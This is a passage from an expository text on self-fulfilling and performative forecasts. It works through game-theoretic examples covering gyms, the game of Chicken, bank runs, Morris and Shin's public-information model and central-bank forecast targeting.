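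Geiger and colleagues assume that people fully trust the forecaster, which they call a first step. They defend the assumption by arguing that once the forecasts are right, everyone else is playing an equilibrium, so a person can't do better by ignoring the forecast than by following it. This is a good reason to keep trusting an accurate forecaster, but it doesn't explain why anyone would trust a new one.

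Many people also never see the forecast. In Geiger and colleagues' cafeteria trial, at most 45 of about 400 daily diners used the app. Such people are less of a problem for the theorem than half-believers, as long as their habits don't depend on the forecast. The forecaster can then treat their behavior as part of the environment, like the opening hours, and apply the theorem to the game among those who read the forecast.

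### Why the equilibrium has to be strict

A forecast of the gym's mixed equilibrium leaves Ann and Ben indifferent between slots, so whether it comes true depends on how they break ties. In Geiger and colleagues' model, indifferent people take the lower-numbered slot, so the forecast fails.

Pure equilibria can have the same problem. Suppose Ann is equally happy in either slot, with or without company, while Ben still wants to be alone. Then (0,1) and (1,0) are both equilibria, but neither is strict, because Ann loses nothing by moving. Under the rule for ties she always goes to slot 0, so the forecast (0,1) comes true and the forecast (1,0) doesn't. A forecast of a strict equilibrium always comes true, but whether a forecast of a non-strict one does depends on how people settle ties.

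Geiger and colleagues cite a 1973 result by Harsanyi that a strict equilibrium exists with probability one if small random disturbances affect the players' payoffs. For example, suppose that Ann and Ben each wake up every morning with a slight private preference for or against slot 0 at the gym, worth anything from −0.1 to 0.1, with every value equally likely. If the forecaster announces a 50 percent chance that each will choose slot 0, then slot 0 is worth 0.5 plus the day's preference, and slot 1 is worth 0.5. Each goes to slot 0 when the preference is positive, which is half the time, so the forecast is right.

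However, a one-point error in the forecast moves the outcome by ten points. If the forecaster announces that each person will take slot 0 with a probability of 51 percent instead of 50, slot 0 is worth 0.49 plus the person's preference for it, while slot 1 is worth 0.51. A person then chooses slot 0 only if that preference is above 0.02, which happens on 40 percent of days.

### Forecasting only the size of the crowd

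So far the forecaster has announced what each named person will do. A traffic service or a large gym can't do this, because its users change from day to day and it may have no right to track them. It can forecast only the total in each slot.

A forecast of totals wouldn't help Ann and Ben, because the forecast that one person will use each slot is correct in both pure equilibria and doesn't tell Ann which slot Ben will use. In a large crowd, totals are enough. One person's choice hardly changes them, and each person cares about how many others use each slot, not who they are.

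Geiger and colleagues' second theorem is that a correct probabilistic forecast of the totals always exists in a large and varied population. By the first theorem, people who follow this forecast are playing a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. They model the population as a continuous range of types and assume that payoffs depend only on a person's type and the share of people in each slot. They also assume that types differ in taste in a way that no level of crowding can cancel. These differences ensure that, whatever the forecast, only a few isolated types are exactly indifferent between slots, and they make up a negligible share of the population. The proof resembles Simon's, but the forecast is now a probability distribution over possible shares, so the proof requires an extension of Brouwer's theorem to infinitely many dimensions.

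Suppose a gym has thousands of members, and each member's liking for the evening slot is a number between 0 and 1. A member goes in the evening if her liking is greater than the share of members she expects to find there. On any given day, the members' likings are evenly spread over a range 0.8 wide. The middle of the range depends on the weather and is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6.

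If the forecaster announces an average evening share of 50 percent, members with a liking above 0.5 go. On the day with the lowest likings, which run from 0 to 0.8, these members are 37.5 percent of the total. On the day with the highest, from 0.2 to 1, they are 62.5 percent. The correct forecast is therefore that the share will be somewhere between 37.5 and 62.5 percent, with all values equally likely. (In this example the members use only the average, so a single number would do.)

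The members' likings must vary, because if every member had a liking of 0.5, they would all react alike, as in the town where everyone had the same threshold. Geiger and colleagues mention another remedy, sending different signals to different people, which they attribute to Mareček and colleagues.

### Private advice

In 1974 Aumann had already described what players can achieve when they receive different signals. In his setup, a mediator draws a combination of actions at random, using probabilities that all the players know, and tells each player only her own action. The probabilities form a *correlated equilibrium* if no player can gain by disobeying when the others obey.

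Aumann illustrates this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each wants the other to swerve. The first number in each cell is the first driver's payoff.

| | Second swerves | Second goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **First swerves** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **First goes straight** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

In each of the two pure equilibria, one driver swerves and the other goes straight. Both equilibria are strict, because a driver who changes alone lowers their payoff from 7 to 6 or from 2 to 0. In the mixed equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 2/3 and gets 4⅔ on average.

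A public forecaster can treat the two drivers equally by tossing a coin and announcing one pure equilibrium for heads and the other for tails. Each driver follows the announcement because both equilibria are strict, and each gets (7 + 2)/2 = 4.5 on average. Aumann points out that any random choice among Nash equilibria is a correlated equilibrium.

A mediator who speaks to the drivers privately can do better. She draws at random from three cards: both drivers swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. She then tells each driver only his own instruction. If both obey, each gets (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5 on average.

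A driver who hears "go straight" knows which card she drew, because only one card gives him that instruction. He gets 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying, because the other driver will swerve. A driver who hears "swerve" knows only that she drew one of the other two cards, so the other driver is equally likely to swerve or go straight. Obeying gives him (6 + 2)/2 = 4 on average and disobeying (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5, so he obeys in this case too.

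The mediator can raise the average payoff to 5.25 by drawing the "both swerve" card with probability 1/2 and each of the other two cards with probability 1/4. But a driver told to swerve then gets 14/3 on average whether or not he obeys, so the problem with ties returns.

No public forecast can match this. If the mediator read out the card on which both drivers swerve, each would expect the other to swerve, so both would go straight and crash. Publishing the probabilities of the three cards doesn't help either. Each driver would then think that the other will swerve with probability 2/3, which leaves him indifferent between swerving and going straight. Even if each driver did swerve two thirds of the time, they would be choosing independently, so they would crash one time in nine, even though the forecast put the probability of a crash at zero. By the first theorem, a public forecast that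 comes true has to be a Nash equilibrium, and in Chicken no Nash equilibrium gives the two drivers more than 9⅓ between them, compared with 10 from the three cards.

The mediator's advice works because it breaks the assumption that nobody has private information about the others. Each driver's instruction is a clue about the other's. The mediator could even phrase her advice as a forecast. A driver told that the other will certainly swerve would go straight. A driver told that there is a 50 percent chance the other will swerve would swerve himself, because 50 percent is below his two-thirds threshold for going straight. Each forecast would be correct given what that driver had heard. The forecasts would stop being correct if the drivers shared them before the game, since two drivers who had both heard "50 percent" would realise that both were about to swerve, and both would go straight.

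## When is a point forecast enough to coordinate people?

The drivers in Chicken do best with private advice, but Ann and Ben at the gym need only a public point forecast of one of their two pure equilibria, (0,1) or (1,0). Before the announcement, Ann has no reason to expect Ben in one slot rather than the other. Announcing (0,1) gives her a reason, and so selects the equilibrium they play.

The number of equilibria grows with the number of people. If ten people share the gym and each wants as little company as possible, every five-five split is an equilibrium, and there are 252 such splits. *The minority game* (2007), a review of games in which people compete for limited space, notes that an equilibrium may benefit some players more than others, which makes it harder for them to settle on one by themselves.

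Góis and colleagues' game about averting a shared disaster has both problems. If three people out of five must pay, there are ten possible groups of payers, and each is an equilibrium. The two who don't pay are better off than the three who do. Still, a trusted forecast that names the three payers comes true, because each of them expects only two others to pay and sees that everyone will be at risk unless she pays too.

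### What an average hides

Suppose everyone in a village enjoys the weekly dance if more than a third of the village comes, and would otherwise rather stay home. There are two pure equilibria, a full hall and an empty one. Over ten weeks the hall is full five times and empty five times. A forecaster averages these turnouts and announces 50 percent, a turnout that has never occurred. Since 50 percent is more than a third, everyone comes, and the forecast is 50 points too low. If the hall had been full three times and empty seven, the forecaster would have announced 30 percent and everyone would have stayed home.

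Forecasting the whole record instead of its average doesn't solve the problem, as an example from Geiger and colleagues shows. A forecaster at the gym starts by announcing (0,0), then each day forecasts a repeat of the previous day's outcome. Each forecast of a collision sends Ann and Ben to the other slot, so the outcomes alternate between (1,1) and (0,0), starting with (1,1). A statistician who treats these days as independent draws from a fixed distribution will assign each outcome a probability of one half.

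If the statistician publishes this forecast, Ann and Ben will both be indifferent between the slots, as they were after a forecast of the mixed equilibrium. Tossing coins made that forecast come true, but if they toss coins after this one, they will end up in different slots half the time, which this forecast said could not happen. Leaving aside the mixed equilibrium, the best forecast is that (0,1) will happen for certain, or that (1,0) will. Neither forecast is in her data, because the data show only how Ann and Ben reacted to other forecasts.

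A forecaster's average forecast can match the average outcome even when every forecast is wrong. In the town where everyone goes out only if the forecast turnout is under 60 percent, suppose the forecaster announces 59 percent on 60 of every 101 nights and 60 percent on the other 41. Everyone goes out on the 60 nights and no one does on the 41, so the average forecast and the average turnout are both 59.4 percent, although each forecast is off by at least 41 points. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, treats a match between overall averages as the weakest in a range of tests. She badly fails a stricter test, which compares forecast and turnout separately for the nights on which she made each forecast.

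### When the average is all that people need

An average is enough if it is the only feature of the forecast that affects anyone's choice. This was true of the large gym in the previous section, where a member's gain from going in the evening is her liking for the evening slot, L, minus the share of members who go then. If she thinks the share is equally likely to be 30 or 70 percent, her expected gain is

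½(L − 0.3) + ½(L − 0.7) = L − 0.5,

which is what it would be if she were sure of 50 percent. The good and bad surprises cancel because each extra point of crowding costs her the same amount.

Geiger and colleagues work out the general case. They write the gain from choosing slot 1 over slot 0 as i + φy + χ. Here i is the person's type, y is the share of people in slot 1, φ is the effect of crowding (negative if people dislike it), and χ is a constant. The gain is linear in y, so its expected value depends only on the mean of the forecast, m, and equals i + φm + χ. A person chooses slot 1 if this is positive, which means that her type is above −φm − χ. On a given day the types are spread evenly from x − δ to x + δ. As long as the cutoff lies in this range, the share who choose slot 1 is

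(x + δ + χ + φm) / 2δ.

The forecast is right on average if m equals the average of this share over all the days that might occur. If x̄ is the average of x, then

m = (x̄ + δ + χ) / (2δ − φ).

For the earlier gym, x̄ = 0.5, δ = 0.4, φ = −1 and χ = 0, so m is 0.9/1.8, or 50 percent. If members minded crowds half as much, φ would be −0.5 and the correct forecast would be 69 percent. The actual share would vary with the weather between about 57 and 82 percent, but knowing this would not change any member's choice.

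Geiger and colleagues count a point forecast as perfect if it equals the mean of the outcomes that follow it, given what the forecaster could know at the time. The forecaster in the town doesn't meet this standard, because neither of her two forecasts is right on average when she makes it.

The linear case also depends on people adopting the forecast as their own belief. Iwase, Tadokoro and Fukuda (2017), in *Self-Fulfilling Signal of an Endogenous State in Network Congestion Games*, assume that the cost of using a road rises linearly with the number of cars, so a driver again cares only about the average. But their drivers already have beliefs about the traffic and combine these with the forecast, giving it more weight if it is more precise. They therefore need to know the forecast's precision as well as its value. Suppose a driver expects 400 cars, with a standard deviation of 100, and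 her navigation system announces 800. If the system's figure also has a standard deviation of 100, she will now expect 600 cars. If its standard deviation is 50, she will expect 720.

### When the average is not enough

Suppose a hall seats 600 people. A resident gains 1 from an evening there if everyone has a seat, loses 3 if the hall is overfull, and gets 0 at home. If q is the chance that the hall will be overfull, going is worth (1 − q) − 3q, so she goes if q is below one quarter. She goes if the forecast is that exactly 500 people will come, but stays home if the forecast is that either 300 or 700 will come with equal probability, although both forecasts average 500.

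When people have preferences like these, there may be a correct probabilistic forecast but no correct point forecast. Suppose the hall has 500 regulars, and each goes if the forecast chance of overcrowding, q, is below her limit. The limits are spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent, so a share 1 − q of the regulars go. Between 0 and 400 visitors also turn up without seeing any forecast, with every number equally likely.

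The correct forecast is that the crowd will be between 333 and 733, with all sizes equally likely. The chance of more than 600 people is then one third. Two thirds of the regulars, or 333 people, accept that risk and go, and the visitors bring the total to between 333 and 733.

The average of this forecast is 533. If the forecaster publishes only that number and the regulars take it literally, they will all conclude that there is room. All 500 will go, and the crowd will average 700. Any other forecast up to 600 has the same effect, while any forecast above 600 keeps every regular at home and leaves an average crowd of 200. No point forecast of the crowd size is right, even on average. The regulars' limits vary smoothly, but they all draw the same conclusion from a single number about whether there is room, so they all switch from going to staying home once the forecast passes 600.

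The forecaster can fix this without publishing the whole distribution. She can announce a different single number, the one in three chance of an overfull hall, which is all the regulars need.

In Góis and colleagues' game, whether a player should pay depends on the chance that her payment will tip the balance. With five players and a threshold of three, she should pay if the probability that exactly two of the other four will pay is greater than the cost of paying, as a fraction of what she stands to lose, divided by the risk of disaster. If the cost is 40 percent and the risk is 80 percent, that probability must be above one half. If the forecast is that two particular people will pay and the other two won't, her payment is certain to be needed, so she pays. If the forecast is that each of the four will pay with a probability of one half, the expected number of other payers is still two,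 but the probability of exactly two is only 6/16, or 37.5 percent, so she doesn't pay.

Forecasters can also publish a range. *Signalling and obfuscation for congestion control* (Mareček, Shorten and Yu, 2014) studies a central agent that broadcasts an interval for each option to people who differ in how averse they are to risk. Suppose one road has a range of 10 to 40 minutes and another 20 to 30. A cautious driver who looks at the worst case takes the second road, and a bold one who looks at the best case takes the first. If the forecaster published only the midpoints, both roads would show 25 minutes, and if one midpoint were slightly lower, everyone would take that road.

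*r-Extreme Signalling for Congestion Control* (2014) gives an example in which publishing a single number for each of two roads makes all the drivers swing back and forth between them, when an even split would be best. In its simulations, publishing intervals instead greatly reduced the swings. These signals report past congestion, but people treat them as forecasts when they choose a road. Intervals help only if drivers differ in how they read them. If all the drivers were equally cautious, they would still choose the same road.

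### When squared error favours the wrong forecast

Even when people respond only to the average, a common way of measuring accuracy can pick the wrong point forecast. Statisticians often judge a forecast by its *squared error*, the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If the forecast is a and the outcome is Y, the expected squared error has two parts:

expected squared error = (a − mean of Y)² + variance of Y.

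The first part is the squared gap between the forecast and the average outcome. The second, the *variance*, measures how widely the outcome varies around its average. A weather forecast doesn't affect the variance, so the forecaster minimizes her expected squared error by announcing the average outcome. But a forecast that people act on can change the variance as well as the average, and the forecaster may then reduce her expected squared error by announcing a forecast that differs from the average outcome it leads to.

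*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives a simple example in which the forecast affects only the variance of the outcome. The mean is always μ, and the standard deviation is ε times the forecast. Suppose a village fair draws 100 visitors on average, but a higher forecast makes attendance more erratic, perhaps because large groups react to it together. If ε is 0.5, the standard deviation is half the forecast.

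| Forecast | Average attendance | Squared gap | Variance | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 80 | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| 60 | 100 | 1,600 | 900 | 2,500 |

Only the forecast of 100 is right on average, but 80 has the lowest expected squared error. In general, the best forecast by this measure is μ/(1 + ε²). A forecaster whose pay depended on squared error would have a reason to announce 80 even if she knew the average would be 100.

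In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the average outcome always equals the forecast, and the standard deviation grows in proportion to it. Every forecast is therefore right on average, but a forecast of zero has the lowest expected squared error, because the standard deviation is then zero too.

The variance of a yes-or-no event is largest when its chance is 50 percent and close to zero when the event is almost certain or almost impossible. Perdomo uses this to build an extreme case. The chance of an event is one percentage point above the forecast if the forecast is 50 percent or less, and one point below it otherwise. No single forecast is exactly right, but a forecaster who switches at random between 50 percent and a number slightly above it is almost perfectly right on average. Her expected squared error is about 0.25, the worst possible in this example. If she announces 0 or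 100 percent instead, she is off by one point, but her expected squared error falls to 0.01 because the outcome is nearly certain.

Perdomo concludes that good forecasters should steer outcomes as well as match them. That makes sense if the aim is to make outcomes easy to predict, but it is a poor rule for coordinating people, who need to know what will happen after the announcement. For example, visitors to the fair who plan for 80 people will on average find 100.

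Geiger and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the variance out of their measure. They square the distance from the forecast to the mean outcome rather than to the outcome itself, and explain in a footnote that ordinary squared error can be lower for a forecast that isn't self-fulfilling than for one that is. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) similarly measures the distance between the forecast probabilities and the probabilities that result from the forecast. In the large gym, both measures of squared error rank the forecasts the same way, because the weather moves the evening share by the same amount whether the forecast is 49 or 51 percent.

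Geiger and colleagues' measure is hard to apply because it relies on the mean outcome, which nobody can observe on a single day. The fair's organisers would have to announce 80 many times before they could be confident that the average was 100. In their cafeteria trial, Geiger and colleagues instead used ordinary squared error, comparing each day's forecast with the queues that formed. They conjecture that, under suitable conditions, the same forecasts eventually score best on both measures. Without such conditions, a method could score better in a trial like this because its forecasts made the queues steadier, even if those forecasts were further from the average queue.

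## What changes when a forecast carries news as well as coordinating people?

In the games so far, people used the forecast to find out what others would do. Often they also want to know about something nobody can observe directly, such as the value of a company or the strength of a bank, and each has some private information about it. A public forecast then gives each person news about it, and because she knows that everyone else has seen the forecast too, she can also use it to help predict how they will act.

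Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, studied how people use a forecast that has both roles. Their model follows John Maynard Keynes, who compared the stock market to a beauty contest in which the prize goes to the voter whose choice is closest to the average choice. Suppose many investors each value a share whose true value, θ, nobody knows. Each investor has a private report, which equals θ plus an error of her own, and everyone sees a public forecast y, which equals θ plus a different error. An investor wants her valuation to be close to θ, but also close to the average valuation, perhaps because she may soon have to sell.

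### How much weight the forecast gets

The *precision* of a report is 1 divided by the variance of its error. Let a be the precision of the public forecast and b the precision of each private report. An investor who cares only about the true value weights the two in proportion to their precision, so the forecast gets a weight of a/(a + b). Now let r, a number between 0 and 1, be the importance of matching other people. An investor's best valuation is

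(1 − r) × (her best guess of θ) + r × (her best guess of the average valuation).

Suppose all the others give the forecast a weight of k and their private reports a weight of 1 − k. Their private errors cancel out on average, so the average valuation is ky + (1 − k)θ. If we put this into the formula, the investor's best valuation becomes

rk × y + (1 − rk) × (her best guess of θ).

The forecast now enters twice, once directly and once through her guess of θ, where it has a weight of a/(a + b). Its total weight is rk + (1 − rk) × a/(a + b). In equilibrium she gives it the same weight as everyone else, so this must equal k. Solving for k gives

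k = a / (a + b(1 − r)).

If a = b = 1 and r = 0.5, investors give the forecast a weight of 2/3, compared with 1/2 if they cared only about accuracy. If the true value is 100 dollars and the forecast is 106, they value the share at 104 on average instead of 103. The higher weight is rational for each investor because it depends on the weight the others use. If the others gave the forecast a weight of 1/2, her own best weight would be 0.625. If they all moved to 0.625, her best weight would be 0.656, and repeating this adjustment leads to 2/3.

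Morris and Shin also explain the result through guesses about guesses. An investor whose private report is 100 and who reads a forecast of 106 puts the true value midway, at 103. Because everyone else has read the forecast too, she expects their average guess to be 104.5. She expects the average investor's estimate of that average to be 105.25, and each further step is closer to 106. Private information gradually drops out of these guesses because only the forecast is common to everyone. Boun My, Cornand and Dos Santos Ferreira (2021), in *Public information and the concern for coordination*, found that laboratory subjects were similarly drawn towards public information.

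People who would rather differ from each other give the forecast less weight, only 1/3 if r is −1 in the formula. Each person relies more on her private report because the others don't have it.

The pull towards the forecast also makes the forecaster look better informed than she is. If she presents 106 dollars as a forecast of the average valuation, she is off by 2 dollars, although she was wrong about the company's value by 6. If she had announced 112, the average would have been 108, so she would have been off by 4 dollars on the average and 12 on the company's value.

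### When a better forecast does harm

In Morris and Shin's model, whatever one investor gains by being closer to the others, the rest lose. They therefore measure welfare only by how close the valuations are to the true value. The average squared error is

k²/a + (1 − k)²/b = (a + b(1 − r)²) / (a + b(1 − r))².

More precise private reports always reduce this error, but a more precise forecast can increase it. The table shows the case where b = 1 and r = 0.75.

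| Precision of the forecast | Weight for accuracy alone | Weight it gets | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No forecast | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 11% | 33% | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 33% | 67% | 1.00 |
| 1 | 50% | 80% | 0.68 |
| 4 | 80% | 94% | 0.22 |

A forecast with a precision of 1/8 is so noisy that people should nearly ignore it, yet it gets a third of the weight and leaves them worse off than no forecast at all. At a precision of 1/2 they break even, and beyond that they gain. In general, a slight improvement in the forecast does harm if and only if

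a < (2r − 1)(1 − r)b.

Svensson (2006), in a comment also titled *Social Value of Public Information*, argued that this result largely supports openness by central banks, although many readers had taken it as a case for saying less. The right-hand side is positive only if r is above 1/2, so people must care more about matching each other than about being right. Its maximum is b/8, at r = 3/4. Extra precision can therefore do harm only if the forecast is less than one eighth as precise as a single person's private information. Svensson thought this very unlikely for a central bank, which spends far more on studying the economy than any private person does. He also showed that a forecast is worse than none only if a is below (2r − 1)b. That is always less than b, so a forecast as precise as one person's private information is better than silence.

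Morris, Shin and Tong accepted both conclusions in a reply published alongside the comment. They added that the threshold for publishing anything can still be quite high, since (2r − 1)b is close to b when r is close to 1. They also noted that the original model assumes unrelated errors, which is wrong if the forecaster and the audience share a mistaken piece of conventional wisdom. In their example, two people with r = 0.5 have private reports that contain such a mistake. A central bank can publish an independent estimate or combine it with a source that contains the same mistake. If the mistake is twice as large in that source as in the private reports, the combined forecast has half the error variance of the independent one, yet publishing it raises people's average squared error from 0.35 to 0.39.

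Svensson had seen this example but thought a different case was more natural. If the bank's source is an average of the private reports, its error is the same size as theirs, and the average squared error falls to 0.20. The disagreement is about how banks get their information, which we can't settle with algebra. Svensson's reply seems decisive for a forecaster who knows more than any one listener and makes her own mistakes. It is less reassuring about a pundit with a large audience and little information.

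The harm also depends on how welfare is measured. According to Hüning and Meub's *Optimal Public Information Dissemination* (2016), Michael Woodford showed in 2005 that the harm disappears if coordination is valuable in itself. Morris and Shin found that the harm grows if society cares about the average action, because averaging cancels out private errors but not the forecaster's.

A forecaster who does face an overreacting audience can give the forecast to fewer people instead of making it vaguer. According to Hüning and Meub, Camille Cornand and Frank Heinemann showed in 2008 that it can be best to make a forecast as precise as possible but give it to only some people. But in Hüning and Meub's own model, the others soon learn roughly what the forecast was from the media or from watching those who have read it. The readers anticipate this and rely on the forecast even more, so the best number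 of readers is smaller than in Cornand and Heinemann's model.

### One equilibrium or two

The investors' game has a single equilibrium at any precisions, while the earlier banking game with two depositors had two pure equilibria. In 1993 Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme showed that a game with two equilibria can be reduced to one if each player observes the payoffs with a small private error. They called such games *global games*. Morris and Shin applied the idea to speculative attacks on currencies in 1998, and it works the same way for bank runs.

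Suppose a bank with many depositors has strength θ, meaning it survives if the share who leave is at most θ. The payoffs are the same as before, so a depositor stays if she thinks the chance of survival is above one third. If everyone knows θ is 0.5, there are again two equilibria, one where all stay and one where all leave.

Now suppose that nobody knows θ and each depositor has only a private report of it, with a small error. A depositor whose report is far below zero is almost sure that the bank will fail even if everyone stays, so she leaves. A depositor with a slightly better report knows that many others probably have reports that bad and will leave, which gives her a reason to leave too. This reasoning continues upwards through better reports. Similar reasoning runs downwards from reports far above one, where depositors stay because the bank would survive even if everyone else left.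 The two chains of reasoning meet at a single cut-off report.

Let t be the strength at which the bank only just survives, so that a share t of depositors leaves. A depositor whose report is exactly at the cut-off has no idea how it ranks among other people's, so she thinks the share with lower reports, who will leave, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 percent. The bank survives if that share is at most t, and the chance of this is t. She is indifferent between staying and leaving when the chance of survival is one third, so t = 1/3. A bank with a strength of 0.5 therefore survives, however small the private errors are, even though it could have failed if everyone had known its strength exactly.

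A public forecast of the bank's strength weakens this argument, because a depositor at the cut-off can now compare her report with something everyone has seen. If the forecast is y and all errors follow bell curves, t must satisfy

a(t − y) − √b Φ⁻¹(t) = √(a + b) Φ⁻¹(2/3),

where Φ⁻¹(t) is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share t of the curve below it. The right-hand side doesn't depend on t. If the left-hand side always falls as t rises, only one value of t can solve the equation. The slope of Φ⁻¹ is never less than √(2π), or about 2.5, so there is exactly one equilibrium for every forecast if

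a ≤ √(2π) × √b.

If a is larger than this limit, some forecasts allow several equilibria. For example, if the private reports have a standard deviation of 0.1, then b is 100 and the condition requires a to be at most 25, so the forecast's standard deviation must be at least 0.2.

If it is 0.3, there is one equilibrium, but the forecast still affects whether a bank survives. After a forecast of 0.5, the bank fails if its strength is below 0.22, and a forecast of 0.3 raises that threshold to 0.34. A bank with a strength of 0.3 would therefore survive after the more optimistic forecast but fail after the more accurate one.

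If the forecast is as precise as the private reports, with a standard deviation of 0.1, a forecast of 0.5 makes both outcomes possible again. In one equilibrium the bank survives unless its strength is practically zero, and in the other it fails unless its strength is practically one. A third equilibrium lies between them, but it is unstable, as in the newspaper example. The forecaster has reported honestly on the bank's strength, but she still can't tell from her report whether there will be a run.

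The condition compares a with the square root of b, so a forecast can restore several equilibria even if it is much less precise than the private reports. If the reports had a standard deviation of 0.01, a forecast with a standard deviation of 0.06 would be precise enough to do this.

Making private information more accurate therefore helps only if public information doesn't improve along with it. Hüning and Meub describe a 2006 model by George-Marios Angeletos and Iván Werning in which some people act first and the rest see a noisy public signal of what they did. That signal can bring back several equilibria. Those who act first rely on private reports, so more accurate reports also make the public signal more informative.

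### A central bank that follows private forecasts

The depositors learned from the forecast, but they couldn't prevent what it predicted. A central bank often can. Suppose private forecasters know about an inflationary pressure of s percentage points that the bank can't see. The bank wants inflation of 2 percent, and it can take c points off inflation by raising interest rates, so inflation will be 2 + s − c. It decides to take off g points for every point by which the private forecast exceeds 2 percent. The correct forecast is then

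P = 2 + s/(1 + g).

| Strength of the bank's reaction, g | Correct forecast if s = 1 | Correct forecast if s = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 9 | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| 99 | 2.01% | 1.99% |

As the bank reacts more strongly, inflation gets closer to the target, but the pressure becomes harder to infer from the forecast. Forecast errors also have a larger effect on inflation. When g is 9, announcing a figure 0.1 points too high lowers inflation by 0.9 points.

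Suppose the central bank sets policy to keep the private inflation forecast at exactly 2 percent. The forecast is then the same whatever the inflationary pressure is, so the bank can't use it to work out how to respond to that pressure. If the bank guesses wrong, inflation won't be 2 percent, and forecasters who know the pressure won't predict 2 percent. So no policy based on the forecast alone can keep a correct forecast at 2 percent.

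*Inflation Forecasts and Monetary Policy* (Bernanke and Woodford, 1997) reached this conclusion in a fuller model, with prices that adjust slowly and shocks to both supply and demand. Bernanke and Woodford found that strict targeting of private forecasts is typically incompatible with any rational expectations equilibrium, and that policies close to it are likely to work badly. They also found that looser rules based on forecasts are especially likely to have many equilibria.

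Many equilibria can arise because inflation this year depends partly on what people expect inflation to be next year. Suppose there are no shocks, and each point by which people expect next year's inflation to exceed the target adds one point to inflation this year. For each of those points, the bank's response to the same forecast lowers inflation this year by three points. If people expect inflation to be half a point below target next year, that expectation lowers this year's inflation by half a point and the bank's response raises it by 1.5, so inflation is one point above target. Next year's inflation will be half a point below target if people then expect it to be a quarter of a point above target the year after. The forecasts alternate between above and below target, moving closer to it each year, and they all come true. They would also all come true if inflation had started two points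 above target, or exactly on it, and nothing in the economy determines which path people will expect. If the bank's response lowered inflation by only one point for each point of expected excess, it would exactly cancel the effect of the expectation, and inflation would always be on target.

Bernanke and Woodford concluded that a central bank must ultimately rely on its own explicit model of the economy. According to Woolsey (2011), in *Bernanke and Woodford on Targeting the Forecast*, they still thought a bank could put private estimates of the shocks into its model. In the first inflation example, forecasters would publish the pressure of one point instead of a forecast of 2.1 percent, and the bank would offset that one point. Woolsey objects that their argument assumes forecasters who all know the true model and have the right data, in which case the bank could hire one. Real forecasters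 disagree, and he would combine their forecasts with the bank's own. That is sensible, but it doesn't remove the difficulty in the table, since a bank that reacts strongly to an average forecast also multiplies the errors in that average.

Regulators face the same difficulty when they watch market prices for signs that a firm is in trouble. Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, in *Market-Based Corrective Actions*, show that prices adjust to the expected intervention and so may reveal less. For example, a low share price might prompt a rescue, but if traders expect the rescue, the price may not fall.

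Intervention can also discourage people from collecting information in the first place. Bond and Goldstein (2009), in *Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention*, find that speculators may have less reason to trade on what they know when a government learns from the price. *Optimal Information Acquisition Under Intervention* (2023) reaches a similar result for forecasters, who have very little incentive to gather private information when a well-informed policymaker acts to prevent what they would predict. If the bank will keep inflation near 2 percent anyway, a forecaster can announce 2 percent every year and be nearly right without doing any research. (All these examples take it for granted that forecasters report what they believe, which a reward for accuracy doesn't always encourage.)

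A central bank that publishes its own forecasts may also find it harder to learn from the market. Morris and colleagues warn that the better the bank is at shaping the market's beliefs, the more it will see "merely its own reflection" there. In the share example, a forecaster who announced 106 and then saw an average valuation of 104 might feel confirmed, although her own forecast had two thirds of the weight in that average. If she knew the weight exactly, she could subtract her influence and recover the true value of 100, but a real bank can only estimate how much attention people pay to it. Morris and Shin (2005) note that the conflict between managing market prices and learning from them would disappear if the bank already knew everything.

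### Announcing the policy or the outcome

A central bank also has to choose what to announce. It can say what it will do, for example by promising to keep interest rates low, and leave people to work out the effect on unemployment. Or it can forecast an unemployment rate, promise to make that forecast come true, and leave people to work out what interest rates this will take.

In *Managing Expectations without Rational Expectations*, Angeletos and Sastry (2019) compare the two. Their policymaker reveals only her plans, not the state of the economy, and always keeps her word. The choice makes no difference if everyone is rational and knows that everyone else has heard and understood her, but it matters when people doubt that others are paying attention.

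Suppose a government can subsidise production, and total output is the average of the subsidy and firms' investment, all measured as changes from their usual level. Each firm bases its investment partly on the subsidy it expects and partly on the output it expects, because it sells more when the economy is doing well. The government announces either a subsidy or a level of output. Every firm hears the announcement but believes that only half of the others did and that the rest will invest no more than usual. If firms had no such doubts, announcing a subsidy of 1 or an output of 1 would lead every firm to invest 1.

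When the government announces a subsidy of 1, a firm expects others to invest too little and output to be too low, so it invests less than 1 itself. When the government promises an output of 1, a firm with the same doubts about others expects a large subsidy, because the government will have to make up for the missing investment. The firm therefore invests more than 1. The size of both errors depends on how much firms care about total output. The table shows each firm's investment when expected output has a weight of 20 or 80 percent in its decision and the expected subsidy has the rest.

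| Weight on expected output | Government announces the subsidy | Government announces the output |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.95 | 1.29 |
| 80% | 0.75 | 1.09 |

Firms do better if they know for certain whichever they care about more, the subsidy or output. Similarly, Angeletos and Sastry's general result is that a policymaker who wants to limit the effect of people's mistakes about each other should announce the outcome if total output feeds back strongly enough into individual decisions, and the policy otherwise. The result also holds if the mistakes are random or come from people reasoning only a few steps ahead. Angeletos and Sastry expect this feedback to be strong in a long slump with interest rates near zero, when people's spending depends heavily on other people's spending, so they advise central banks to talk about unemployment then instead of interest rates.

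## What does a forecaster announce when it is rewarded for accuracy?

Most of the forecasters so far announced what they believed, or whatever would come true. Real forecasters are often rewarded for accuracy. A firm may pay its economists more when their forecasts are accurate, and engineers build prediction software by adjusting it until its errors shrink. Such rewards can encourage honesty about the weather, but when people act on the forecast, the same rewards can give a forecaster a reason to announce something she knows is wrong.

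### Paying for honest probabilities

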